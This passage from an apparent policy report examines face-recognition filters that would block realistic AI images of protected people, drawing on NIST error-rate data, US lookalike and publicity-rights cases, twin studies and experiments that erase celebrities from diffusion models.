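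In the March 2026 one-to-one results, an algorithm from the firm Iris ID ranked 112th of more than 350 in a test on border photographs. It missed 1.08% of true matches with f set at one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. So more than a hundred algorithms could do better than the invented filter above, at least on these photographs.

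The leading algorithms do far better. NIST's one-to-many ranking compares miss rates after fixing false alarms at 3 in every 1,000 searches (Biometric Update, *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*). In February 2023, an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) put the miss rate of an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC at 0.15%, with one false alarm per 1,000 searches. In an August press release about NIST's testing, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said that its newest algorithm had ranked first again, and that its errors in matching visa photographs with border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its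 2025 entry.

These results suggest that the worked example is pessimistic. If the formula holds, three false alarms per 1,000 searches of 12 million people imply an f of about one in four billion. At that rate, a filter with a 10,000-person list would wrongly block two or three of every million faces of people not on it. A service that licensed one of these programs, and only had to check clear, front-facing photographs against a list of famous people, could rarely miss a listed person and rarely block anyone else.

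The NO FAKES Act, however, would protect everybody. If the list held all of the roughly 340 million Americans and f were still one in four billion, a completely invented face would match some real person about 8% of the time. With eight billion people on the list, the figure would be 86%. These figures are extrapolations, because no benchmark comes near that scale. Most of the matches would be to private individuals, and the bill excuses purely coincidental resemblance to them. The operator would also have to collect the face of every person it wanted to protect.

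An old face-recognition algorithm can perform much worse than a new one. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one gave a score that 48% of pairs of strangers would also reach. A service that still used such an algorithm might do little better than chance at filtering famous faces.

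### From border photographs to generated pictures

Grother lists the conditions under which a face search will succeed every time: the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, the new image has few quality problems, and nobody has manipulated it. Even then he adds caveats, including twins, hidden faces and deliberate attacks. A generated picture of a real person fails the manipulation condition, and often the quality condition too.

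None of the NIST evaluations that Grother lists measures how often a matcher recognises a real person in a generated picture. The nearest is a test of software that detects morphs, which are single images blended from two people's faces. A morph resembles both people, so criminals can use one to share a passport. A user who asked a generator to mix two actors would pose a similar problem. The result might match both actors, or it might fall below the threshold for each while fans still recognised one of them.

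Measuring misses on generated faces is difficult in principle too. Every photograph in NIST's tests shows a particular person, so there is a correct answer to check a matcher against. A generated face only resembles someone to some degree, and somebody has to decide how much resemblance is enough. If another matcher makes that decision, the test measures whether two programs agree. Verma and colleagues compared generated faces with real ones to find out when a model had learned a celebrity, and the unlearning experiments later in this report rely on an automatic celebrity detector. Such studies depend on matchers working at least partly on generated faces, but none of them measures how often a filter would miss a protected face.

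Grother tested difficult photographs using his own face. He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. In the 2026 version, they ranked him first with a high score from photographs that included a full profile and a face in shadow. In an earlier round, 15 algorithms from about 2023 did the same when he wore sunglasses. One man's holiday photographs are weaker evidence than a benchmark, but they suggest that a turned head or sunglasses no longer prevent a good algorithm from recognizing someone.

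A filter acts only on scores above its threshold, so a correct match that ranks first with a low score doesn't trigger it. A police investigator, by contrast, can look through the eight most similar faces even if all the scores are low. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* report on one-to-many searches found in 2019 that in at least 5% of images the correct match scored too low to be told apart from a false one. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but in Grother's 2026 demonstration a search with one photograph still ranked him first with only a weak score, and a search with another left him outside the top 50.

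Age causes more trouble. Grother reports that a February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, tested on a database of 1.6 million people, did best on people aged 30 to 60. When the stored photograph showed a young teenager and the new one was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. A user can create the same kind of age gap by asking a generator for a famous singer at 14 or an actor at 90. An operator could store photographs of each listed person at several ages, but each photograph adds to N.

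Small faces lead to the opposite error, a false match. Grother shows that a matcher can give two different people a high score when a face measures only 32 by 24 pixels. False matches also become more likely as the head turns away. Generated street scenes and stadiums are full of small, turned faces that don't depict real people, so an operator might sensibly skip any face below a certain size. But a user could then evade the filter by putting a senator in the background.

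Stylised pictures matter less, because the NO FAKES Act covers only highly realistic replicas. Glossy video-game renders and heavily retouched portraits are borderline, since a court might or might not call them highly realistic. A face matcher trained on photographs may give these images low match scores even when a person would easily recognise the subject.

Grother rates software far above humans at comparing unfamiliar faces, but he notes that humans may do better with people they know well. So a picture of a private individual could score below a good matcher's threshold, even if his photograph were on the list, and still convince his neighbours.

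Some critics have faulted NIST for testing with better images than real-world systems receive. NIST replies that image quality affects misses more than false matches. Poor photographs cause more misses, but many false matches occur even between excellent portraits, and poor quality may make them more or less common, depending on the algorithm. For a filter on generated pictures, the benchmark's miss rates are therefore probably too optimistic, and its false match rates could be too high or too low.

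### Whose faces match wrongly, and whose go unrecognised

NIST published its first large study of differences in face recognition between demographic groups in December 2019. infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) reports that the study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, all from government databases. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) report on demographics used country of birth in place of race, and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

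The study found higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and very young. Some algorithms developed in Asia and some one-to-many algorithms were exceptions.

The security industry objected that the rates were small in absolute terms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. The rate for Black women was ten times the 0.01% for white men, but still only one in a thousand. That may be good enough for unlocking a phone, where the program makes one comparison, but NIST answers that the chance of a false match grows with the length of the list. With 10,000 names on the list, a filter with those rates would block practically every innocent Black woman and 63% of innocent white men. The operator would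 have to raise the threshold to make the filter usable, and some groups could still have a much higher rate than others.

In 2022 NIST showed the effect in searches against 1.6 million people. It set one algorithm's threshold to give a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 searches for men aged 30 to 45. At the same threshold, the rate for another sex and age group was 1 in 35. A NIST report that year proposed standard ways to express such gaps as a single number. One method divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups have rates of 1, 1, 1 and 16 in a million, the geometric mean is 2 in a million and the algorithm scores 8.

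The gaps have not closed since. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gives an overall false-match rate of 3 in 100,000. Grother's June 2026 slides break down the results for one March 2023 algorithm at that threshold. Polish men aged 20 to 35 falsely matched each other in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons, Kenyan women aged 20 or under in about 1 in 200, and Nigerian women over 65 in about 1 in 72.

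NIST's one-to-many tests show the same pattern. For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold so that 2 in 1,000 searches with photographs of East European women produced a false alarm. Grother reports that one algorithm, at that setting, gave false alarms in 1 of every 16 searches for East Asian women. In another example from NIST, the rate for East Asian women was 40%, about 200 times the rate for East European women. This is partly because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which created more chances of a false match, but that difference can't account for a factor of 200. Other algorithms did much better, and NIST points to one that kept every group within three times the rate for East European women.

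Misses follow a different pattern, and NIST finds that they vary much less between groups than false matches do.

| | False matches: innocent faces blocked | False non-matches: protected faces let through |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | More common for women | In Grother's Clearview example, more common for women, except among teenagers |
| Age | More common for the old and very young | Least common from 30 to 60; high for people first photographed in their early teens |
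| Region of birth | More common for people born in East Asia and Africa, with exceptions | Smaller differences, which depend heavily on photo quality |
| Skin tone | NIST's tables use region of birth instead | More common when a camera under-exposes dark skin or over-exposes fair skin |

Region of birth is a poor substitute for skin tone. NIST groups India with Afghanistan and Nepal, for instance. Its one-to-many demographic tests also leave out countries with a lot of recent migration between continents, such as the United States, Britain and France. The tests therefore provide little evidence about accuracy for a Black Londoner or an American with one Korean parent, who are among the people most likely to use an English-language image service.

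### Why the error rates differ

The two kinds of error have different causes. NIST attributes most false matches to real anatomical similarity between faces, so a program must learn to tell similar faces apart. If its training photographs included few West African women, it learns to do this less well for them, and their embeddings end up close together. Scores between strangers in that group are then higher overall, so more of them pass a fixed threshold. NIST adds that developers have generally not trained their programs to make false match rates equal across groups.

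The exceptions support this explanation. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, as Grother shows with one that CloudWalk submitted in 2020. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, Chinese developers should have had the same trouble as everyone else. This suggests that developers can fix much of the problem, though it doesn't prove that training data is the only cause.

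Misses have more to do with how the photo is taken. Too little light loses detail in dark skin, and too much loses it in fair skin. A camera at a fixed height photographs tall people from below, which tilts the face. Changes in appearance also cause misses, which is why systems miss teenagers so often.

Some of these causes might not affect generated images, because a generator has no camera and can light every face well and place it at eye level. But it may draw some groups less accurately than others, and a poor likeness of a listed person would lower the matcher's score. A miss could then come from either the generator or the matcher, and NIST's figures can't separate the two. Those figures apply most directly to the photographs that users upload.

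### One threshold or several

In the worked example, suppose f is one in a million for most people but ten times higher for one group, a smaller gap than several of those above. With 10,000 names on the list, the filter wrongly blocks about 9.5% of innocent faces in that group and about 1% of other innocent faces. If the group makes up 100,000 of the 990,000 innocent pictures, or about a tenth, it receives about 9,500 of the 18,400 wrongful blocks, or more than half. The share of all blocks that are mistaken rises from half to about two thirds.

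If the false-match rate f is one in four billion, as the leading programs' results imply, a group with ten times that rate would face only about 25 wrongful blocks per million faces. So the first remedy is to use a more accurate matcher, provided it remains accurate on the pictures the service handles.

The filter's effect on each group also depends on who is on the list, because NIST finds that most false matches occur between people of the same sex and from the same region. The example ignores this by assuming that everyone on the list is equally easy to confuse with members of the group. Suppose instead that only 500 of the 10,000 listed people belong to the affected group, and that false matches happen only within groups. The filter then blocks about 0.5% of the group's innocent faces and about 0.95% of everyone else's, despite the tenfold gap in false match rates.

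A filter's fairness also depends on who is missing from its list. If a company that began with Hollywood stars and American politicians added 2,500 Nigerian actresses and musicians to give them the same protection, the rate of wrongful blocks for Nigerian women not on the list would rise from 0.5% to 3%. Adding more of a group's famous members to the list means wrongly blocking more of its ordinary members, and the increase is largest for groups whose faces the program confuses most.

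An operator could give each group its own threshold, set high enough that f is one in a million for everyone. In the original example, this would cut the group's wrongful blocks from 9.5% to 1% without changing anything for anyone else.

To apply a different threshold to each group, the filter has to know which group a face belongs to. NIST notes that a system usually cannot adjust itself to the person in the photograph. It would need a second classifier to guess each person's sex and ethnicity, which would make its own errors and have no good answer for people of mixed descent. Many people would object to an image service that sorted them by race to treat them equally, and European data-protection law specially restricts data that reveals ethnic origin. Users might also find ways to fool the classifier and get the more lenient threshold.

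Setting the threshold separately for each person on the list would avoid most of this. The operator knows who those people are, so it can compare each of them in advance with a large, varied collection of strangers and choose the score that one stranger in a million would exceed. A listed actress whom the program often confuses with other women would get a high threshold, and nobody would have to classify the users. Because most false matches happen within groups, this should also remove much of the difference between groups. However, estimating a one-in-a-million rate for one person takes suitable faces from several million strangers, and more if the threshold has to hold within that person's own group.

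NIST recommends a simpler approach, which is to use a single threshold strict enough to keep false alarms acceptable for the worst-affected group. This requires no classifier, and everyone else gets fewer wrongful blocks than they otherwise would. However, the filter also misses more listed people in every group.

All three options reduce wrongful blocks but increase misses. When thresholds are set by group or by listed person, most of the additional misses involve protected people from the affected group. If a higher match threshold stops the filter from confusing other Nigerian women with a Nigerian actress, it will also let through more fakes of her. Only a program that tells these women apart more accurately would help both her and them, and NIST's results show that some programs are many times better at this than others.

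## Lookalikes: court rulings and recognition experiments

Some of the faces that a matcher confuses would fool people too. A filter may correctly detect that a picture resembles somebody on its protected list but be unable to determine whether it shows that person, a double or someone who doesn't exist. American courts dealt with this problem decades before image generators, in cases about adverts that used human doubles, a soundalike singer and a robot. Those cases depended mostly on whom the advert as a whole brought to mind and what it led people to believe, and a face matcher measures neither.

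### Four imitations in court

In 1983 Christian Dior ran a magazine advert showing a fictional wedding. The guests included three real celebrities and, behind them, a woman who looked like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. The advertisers knew that Onassis would almost certainly refuse, so they used Barbara Reynolds, a secretary supplied by a lookalike agency. Reynolds protested that she was only using her own face.

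In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, ruled against Reynolds. New York's privacy statute requires written consent to use a person's "portrait or picture" in adverts. The judge held that a photograph of one person can be a portrait of another if the advertiser has contrived the resemblance. Small differences between the faces didn't matter, because the overall impression counted. But he barred Reynolds only from posing as Onassis in commercial adverts, so she could still work as a lookalike at parties, on television and in plays.

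The same agency supplied Phil Boroff, a double of the film director Woody Allen, to a video rental chain called National Video. Its advert showed Boroff leaning on a shop counter beside cassettes of Allen's films. In *Allen v. National Video, Inc.* (1985), Judge Motley of the federal trial court in Manhattan held that a double's photograph counts as a portrait of the celebrity only if most people who could identify a real photograph of the celebrity would be likely to mistake it for one. She declined to rule that the advert met this test, partly because Boroff had a wider face and larger eyebrows than Allen.

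Allen won anyway under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that covers trademarks and misleading advertising. He only had to show that consumers were likely to be confused about whether he endorsed the shop. One version of the advert credited a "celebrity double" in tiny print, but a reader who noticed it could still think Allen had approved. Motley let Boroff keep working as a lookalike wherever the context made it completely clear that he was one and that Allen was not involved. Allen won another Lanham Act claim over a lookalike advert in *Allen v. Men's World Outlet, Inc* (1988).

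The next case, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), was about a voice. Ford's advertising agency asked whether Bette Midler would sing in a car commercial, and her manager said no. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been Midler's backup singer for ten years, and told her to imitate Midler's record as closely as she could. The Ninth Circuit held that sellers who deliberately imitate the distinctive, widely known voice of a professional singer commit a tort in California. The judges relied on an earlier case about a cigarette commercial, in which some viewers had recognised a racing driver from his car although they could not see his face.

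Samsung went further and used no human at all. Its advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery beside the letter board of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, posed like the show's hostess, Vanna White. The judges in the Ninth Circuit's *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1992) agreed that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute. The majority still let her sue under the state's judge-made right of publicity, because an advertiser can appropriate somebody's identity without copying her face. One judge dissented, saying he could find no California decision that went so far. Both Ninth Circuit rulings only allowed the claims to go to trial. The University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity* lists the eventual awards as $400,000 for Midler and $403,000 for White.

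Motley's distinction between depictions and living lookalikes is hard to apply to generated faces. She reasoned that a drawing or a mannequin exists only to represent something or someone, so it is a portrait if people recognise the subject. Boroff, however, was a living man with a right to his own face. A generated face is more like a drawing, because it doesn't belong to anyone who needs it to earn a living. But someone who generates a character may not have a subject in mind, as someone drawing a portrait does.

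LeBron James's complaint over the Bron advert largely avoids this difficulty, because the tattoos and No. 23 jersey it describes can hardly be a coincidence. The complaint also comes close to an example in *White*, where the judges said that any sports viewer would think of Michael Jordan if they saw a robot dunking a basketball in a red No. 23 uniform. However, the federal court in Manhattan where James sued doesn't have to follow *White*, and Motley read New York's privacy statute as too narrow to cover a person's general persona.

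### How matchers score doubles and twins

Twins are the most extreme lookalikes, and NIST has tested face-recognition programs on them. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) used 5,938 photographs of 698 pairs. Most of the pairs had posed for high-quality portraits at festivals for twins, and the other 152 pairs came from immigration records. The researchers set each program's threshold so that it would falsely match one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex. The table gives the results on the festival portraits for five programs that were among the most accurate on ordinary police photographs.

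| People compared | Pairs declared the same person |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01%, by design |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9% to 16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3% to 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

Programs that did better on ordinary photographs did no better on twins. A few programs rarely matched identical twins to each other, but they also failed to match two photographs of the same twin. The researchers found that raising the threshold enough to separate twins would make a program miss so many true matches that it would be useless. Both photographs in each festival comparison were taken on the same day, so a filter that compares a new selfie with an old picture of a listed twin might match somewhat less often.

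According to Grother, identical twins make up 0.7% of the US population and fraternal twins 2.4%, and 58% of fraternal pairs are the same sex. If famous people are twins as often as everyone else, a protected list of 10,000 people contains about 70 identical twins and 140 same-sex fraternal twins. Their twins, roughly 200 people who are presumably mostly private individuals, could be unable to edit their own photographs because of a famous brother or sister.

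*Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* found that a neural network surpassed humans at telling identical twins apart in photographs taken from different angles. This is compatible with NIST's results. In NIST's data, two photographs of one twin tended to score higher than photographs of the two siblings, so a program can often tell which pair is which by comparing the scores. But a filter uses a threshold meant to separate strangers, and both scores are above it, so the filter treats the twins as the same person.

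Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that programs could tell twins apart by skin texture, such as the pattern of pores, if the photographs were sharp enough. This might help with uploaded photographs, but it's less promising for generated pictures because a generator can invent pores that belong to neither twin.

Unrelated doubles are harder to study because researchers have to find them first. For a 2022 paper in *Cell Reports*, the geneticist Manel Esteller and his team recruited 32 pairs from the work of François Brunelle, an artist who has collected pictures of lookalikes since 1999 (Scimex's *People who look alike are likely to have similar DNA*). The team used three face-recognition programs, MatConvNet, Custom-Net and a Microsoft service, to measure how alike each pair looked. The programs matched 16 of the pairs, according to EpiGenie's *Multiomic Face-off Finds the Factors That Lead to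 Look-alikes*.

The software also classed as doubles about half of the people whom the photographer, Brunelle, had picked out. A filter's operator couldn't use this figure as a false match rate, because the team was measuring likeness for a genetic study, not testing the software at a security threshold. The figure also doesn't show how common doubles are, since Brunelle had gone looking for them.

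### When people and programs disagree

The other 16 pairs may matter more, because they looked alike to a photographer but not to the software, and the law is concerned with how people see a face.

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared the judgements of 177 people with those of ten face-recognition networks on pairs of photographs. When both photographs showed the same person, people and networks agreed to some extent about which pairs looked most alike. The average rank correlation was 0.27, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. When the photographs showed different people, many of the correlations were negative, meaning that the pairs a network scored as more similar tended to be ones that people found less similar.

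The software predicts human judgments of resemblance least well when two faces belong to different people, as a celebrity's and a double's do. A filter may therefore block a man whom nobody would mistake for Woody Allen and pass one whom people would. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the convincing doubles, but also more people whom the software matches to Allen and humans would not.

The legal tests also differ from comparing two photographs side by side. Motley's test considers only what people who could already identify Allen would think on seeing a single picture. For a private individual, those people are mostly family and friends. LexPlug's *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc* summarises a 1984 case about a company that used a photograph of a mother and her four-year-old daughter in magazine adverts. The photograph showed them from behind as they bathed in a stream. New York's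 highest court held that a picture can be somebody's portrait even with no face visible, provided the person can be identified from it.

### A double who agrees to be depicted

If Boroff uploaded a selfie today and asked for a plain headshot for his acting website, he would be using his own face with his own consent, and the rulings give Allen no good ground to object. But if he asked for a picture of himself at a shop counter, holding up a membership card beside a stack of Allen's films, he would be recreating the advert that Allen stopped.

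A face matcher that confuses the two men blocks both pictures. One that distinguishes them by Boroff's wider face allows both. Better face recognition therefore avoids blocking the lawful picture but lets the unlawful advert through, because the two pictures show the same face and differ in their props, caption and use.

Boroff's consent was also limited. His agent's contract allowed one or two appearances in a single magazine, with a disclaimer. National Video also put the photograph on shop-counter cards and in a magazine for its franchisees, without the disclaimer, and Motley held that this violated Boroff's own rights. The company had therefore wronged both Boroff and Allen. In such a case, a service would need to check both men's permissions, but a matcher with only Allen on its list would alert it only to his.

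### An invented character who looks like an actress

In *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user called Katje describes generating characters for stories and showing some of the faces to Gemini, Google's chat model. Gemini's reply was that one face shared features with the actress Jennifer Lawrence but wasn't her. Google's image service sometimes refused to work further on such pictures, with only vague reasons such as "Other" or "Safety". Katje concluded that a filter had misidentified the characters as celebrities.

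This is a guess about the cause. Gemini named Lawrence for many of the faces, including one with dark skin, so its comparisons don't look reliable. Its remarks also aren't similarity scores from a face-matching system. The person who replied agreed that a filter against deepfakes was responsible, but offered no record of these refusals. One user's account is also not enough to tell how often this happens.

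In all four rulings, somebody had deliberately imitated a star. *Midler* covers only deliberate imitation. New York's privacy statute, as Motley described it, does not require the imitation to be deliberate. A plaintiff must show that someone used her portrait commercially without written permission, and the user's knowledge matters only for extra damages. It is unresolved whether an accidental resemblance counts as a "portrait." The law firm FKKS describes a case in which a man claimed that a composite film character used his identity. The court dismissed his privacy claim because merely suggesting somebody's characteristics does not violate the statute.

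The NO FAKES Act would not excuse a coincidental resemblance to a star like Lawrence, but liability would still depend on what the person who posted the picture knew. Someone who publishes a character after a service's filter has warned that it looks like Lawrence would find it harder to claim they didn't know.

Katje's follow-up post says that one of the characters began as a photograph of a friend, taken from behind, and that Katje asked the model to turn her round and invent a face. Katje doesn't mention whether the friend had agreed to this. If Katje is right about the filter, it protected Lawrence, whom nobody had asked for, but not the friend, who was in the source photograph. Under *Cohen*, the friend might have a claim if somebody used the picture in an advertisement and she could be identified from it.

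Image models can also produce lookalikes of private people by accident. In *AI generated character(s) accidentally resembling real life people* (2025), a thread on Adobe's forum, a user recalls generating an image virtually identical to a close friend who had no internet presence. No filter would have caught the likeness, and only someone who knew the friend would have noticed it.

### Caricatures, costumes and sets

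People may recognise the subject of a caricature at once, but a face matcher may miss it, as with other stylised pictures. That is the right result for a newspaper cartoon, and NO FAKES does not cover cartoons. In New York, however, the *Onassis* judge counted sketches, cartoons and caricatures as portraits, and said that people may caricature a public figure as comment but not to sell goods. A developer could train a matcher to recognise caricatures, but it would then block those made as comment as well as those made to sell goods.

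*White* poses the opposite problem, because the robot had no human face to match. To catch it, a service would need a model that looked at the whole picture and connected the wig, the gown and the letter board. A current image-reading model could probably do this. Deciding what to refuse is harder. *White* covers an advert that exploits somebody's identity, and the judges said that parody arguments were better suited to non-commercial parodies. Someone who wants a picture of a friend dressed as Vanna White for a Halloween invitation has no commercial purpose.

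State laws also differ. In a New York case that both the *Onassis* and *Allen* rulings discuss, a commercial copied a bandleader's famous New Year's Eve performance using an actor who didn't look like him, and the bandleader lost. A filter strict enough to satisfy *White* would therefore refuse some adverts that New York's privacy statute allowed.

### Intent, history, review and appeal

When a picture resembles a protected person, the service could examine the rest of the request before deciding whether to refuse. It could allow Boroff's headshot but look more closely at the picture of him with the film cassettes. Several kinds of extra evidence could help, though each has gaps.

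The user's intent is often the most telling factor. Ford's agency had asked for Midler before it hired her imitator, and Samsung's side called its robot picture the "Vanna White" ad. A prompt for "a man everyone will think is Woody Allen" would show intent just as clearly, but a careful user wouldn't write it. Good intentions don't settle the matter either. Allen won even though Motley did not find that National Video had meant to fool anyone into thinking he was in the picture.

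Prompt history is harder to fake than a statement of intent because the service keeps the record. It could have shown that Katje began with the back of a friend's head and never named an actress. But the record restarts when a user uploads a picture made elsewhere, and a list of physical traits can produce a star's likeness without naming the star. Katje suggested that the service check for the invisible watermark in its own pictures as proof that a face was artificial. The watermark would prove only that the picture was artificial, because a deepfake of Lawrence from the same generator would carry the same mark.

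Human reviewers can weigh props, captions and jokes, much as a jury would. But they'd have to know the famous person to apply Motley's test, and one reviewer's opinion is weak evidence of what most people would think. The filter in the earlier worked example blocked about 19,350 of every million pictures, so spending 30 seconds on each blocked picture would take about 160 hours. Reviewers who see only the blocked pictures also never see the doubles the matcher missed.

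An appeal would help Boroff or a star's twin, who could prove their identity with a passport and a live video. It wouldn't help with an invented character, who has no identity to prove. The reply to Katje offered no appeal, only advice to prompt for mixed ancestry and facial imperfections. If the matcher can't tell Boroff from Allen, though, exempting Boroff's face after a successful appeal would also let his account make pictures of Allen. Allen couldn't appeal, because nobody would tell him that the service had let a picture through.

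## Experiments that remove a likeness from the model

Unlearning removes a likeness from the model's weights, so it still works when someone runs the model without filters. In experiments, it has removed most traces of a few famous people from images generated from their names. But it usually makes other people less recognisable too, and most of the methods target names rather than faces that users upload.

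### The first methods

At every step, a diffusion model predicts which part of the image is noise, and the prompt guides the model by changing that prediction. With "Brad Pitt" in the prompt, the prediction differs slightly from the one the model would make with no prompt. Over many steps these differences add up to Pitt's face.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, trains the model to reverse the difference. It minimises the average of

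‖ε(xₜ, c, t) − [ε₀(xₜ, t) − η(ε₀(xₜ, c, t) − ε₀(xₜ, t))]‖²

Here xₜ is the partly denoised image at step t, and c is the prompt that names the person. The new model predicts the noise ε, and a frozen copy of the original predicts ε₀. Where ε₀ appears without c, the frozen copy gets no prompt. The number η sets the strength of the erasure, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two predictions.

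The term in round brackets is the change that the name makes to the model's prediction. Suppose that, for one number in the image, the original model predicts 10 without a prompt and 13 with the name. If η is 1, the new model is trained to predict 7, which shifts the prediction away from the face by the same 3 that the name had added. If η is 0, it is trained to predict 10, the same as with an empty prompt. The images xₜ come from the model itself, so a developer needs the person's name but no photographs.

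Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, replaces the training with a formula. It changes only the cross-attention layers, where the network combines the prompt with the picture. In each of these layers, tables of weights convert the text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt, into signals that steer the picture. For each such table W, UCE looks for a new table W′ that minimises

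Σ‖W′e − Wa‖² + Σ‖W′p − Wp‖²

where e is the embedding of a name to erase, a is that of a neutral phrase such as "a man", and p is that of a phrase to preserve. The first sum makes the erased name steer the picture as the neutral phrase did, and the second keeps everything on the preservation list as it was. This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

W′ = (ΣWaeᵀ + ΣWppᵀ)(Σeeᵀ + Σppᵀ)⁻¹

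where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. A computer can work this out in one step, without any training.

Under this formula, erasing one person can also damage the model's depiction of another. Suppose a third name's embedding is 60% e and 40% p, and the edit works perfectly for e and p. The third name's signal then moves in the same direction as the erased name's, but 60% as far. Adding the third name to the preservation list would produce only a compromise, because no single table can erase e while fully preserving both p and the third name.

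In 2024, MACE (mass concept erasure) extended this approach to as many as 100 celebrities in one model. It combines a closed-form edit of the cross-attention layers with a small LoRA add-on for each person. A segmentation program marks where the person appears in generated pictures, and training weakens the link between the name and that area. MACE then merges all the add-ons into the model. Researchers now use ESD, UCE and MACE mainly as baselines for newer methods.

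### Ten celebrities at once

In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a bare name causes much of the collateral damage. When the prompt is just "Barack Obama", the model also tends to draw a business suit or an American flag, and training suppresses those along with the face. An edit trained on the bare name also tends to work less well when the name appears in a longer description.

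Diversified Unlearning trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in the person. The new model has to respond to "Henry Cavill waving" as the original would respond to a neutral prompt such as "a man waving". For UCE, which has no such training, the method instead mixes 0.1% of the embedding of phrases like "a man" into the embedding of the name.

They added this to five existing methods and erased ten celebrities, including Margot Robbie, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, from Stable Diffusion at once. They then generated 2,000 pictures from prompts for the ten and 1,500 from prompts for 15 other celebrities. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an AI model that reads images, rated how well each picture matched a reference picture of the celebrity from 0 to 4, and they converted the average ratings into percentages.

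| Base method | Ten erased people: base method alone | Ten erased people: with Diversified Unlearning | 15 others: base method alone | 15 others: with Diversified Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8% | 5.5% | 31.7% | 46.2% |
| UCE | 4.5% | 2.8% | 31.4% | 24.4% |
| AP | 13.6% | 6.1% | 15.0% | 51.2% |
| AGE | 18.8% | 12.6% | 7.0% | 12.6% |
| ACE | 29.5% | 13.5% | 76.7% | 75.1% |

Diversified Unlearning improved the erasure every time, but no combination both erased the ten people thoroughly and preserved the others well. The UCE version was the most thorough at erasing the ten, but the others scored 24.4%. The ACE version preserved the others best, but the erased people still scored 13.5%.

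These scores are averages of likeness ratings, so they don't measure how often the celebrity is recognizable. A picture rated 1 almost certainly shows somebody else, but it counts as 25% in the average. A score of 5.5% could therefore mean that one picture in 18 is a perfect likeness, or that 22% of the pictures show somebody vaguely similar and none shows the celebrity.

The damage also grows with the number of people erased. When Pham and colleagues erased only Henry Cavill with the ESD version of their method, other celebrities scored 85.4%. That score fell to 46.2% after ten removals. With the ACE version, it fell less, from 83.9% to 75.1%.

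### Removal from faster models

Developers increasingly distil image models, which means training a copy to do in two to eight steps what took the original 50 to 100. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents CePU, an unlearning method for these copies that trains on pairs of pictures. The model first generates a picture of Angelina Jolie. An editing procedure then adds noise to the picture and removes the noise under a different prompt, which gives much the same scene with somebody else in it. Training makes the model favour the second picture even when the prompt asks for Jolie.

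A few-step model has to predict nearly the same final picture from any amount of noise. CePU uses this property. Let D(x) be the squared difference between the final pictures that the model predicts from two neighbouring noise levels of picture x, and let D₀(x) be the same quantity for the original model. The main part of the loss is

−log σ(β[(D(x⁻) − D₀(x⁻)) − (D(x⁺) − D₀(x⁺))])

where x⁻ is the picture of Jolie, x⁺ is its replacement, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. Minimising this makes the model's predictions more consistent for the replacement and less consistent for Jolie. A second term keeps its output for the replacement prompts close to the original's.

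The researchers removed one person at a time from two versions of DreamShaper, a model based on Stable Diffusion, and generated every picture in four steps. They used a program called the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to check whether each picture showed the right celebrity.

| Model and person removed | Target recognised: before | Target recognised: after | Other celebrities recognised: before | Other celebrities recognised: after |
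|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper 8, Angelina Jolie | 60.9% | 0% | 68.0% | 55.1% |
| DreamShaper 8, Brad Pitt | 57.8% | 0% | 68.0% | 58.6% |
| DreamShaper 7, Angelina Jolie | 79.7% | 18.8% | 69.1% | 49.6% |
| DreamShaper 7, Brad Pitt | 62.5% | 7.8% | 69.1% | 57.0% |

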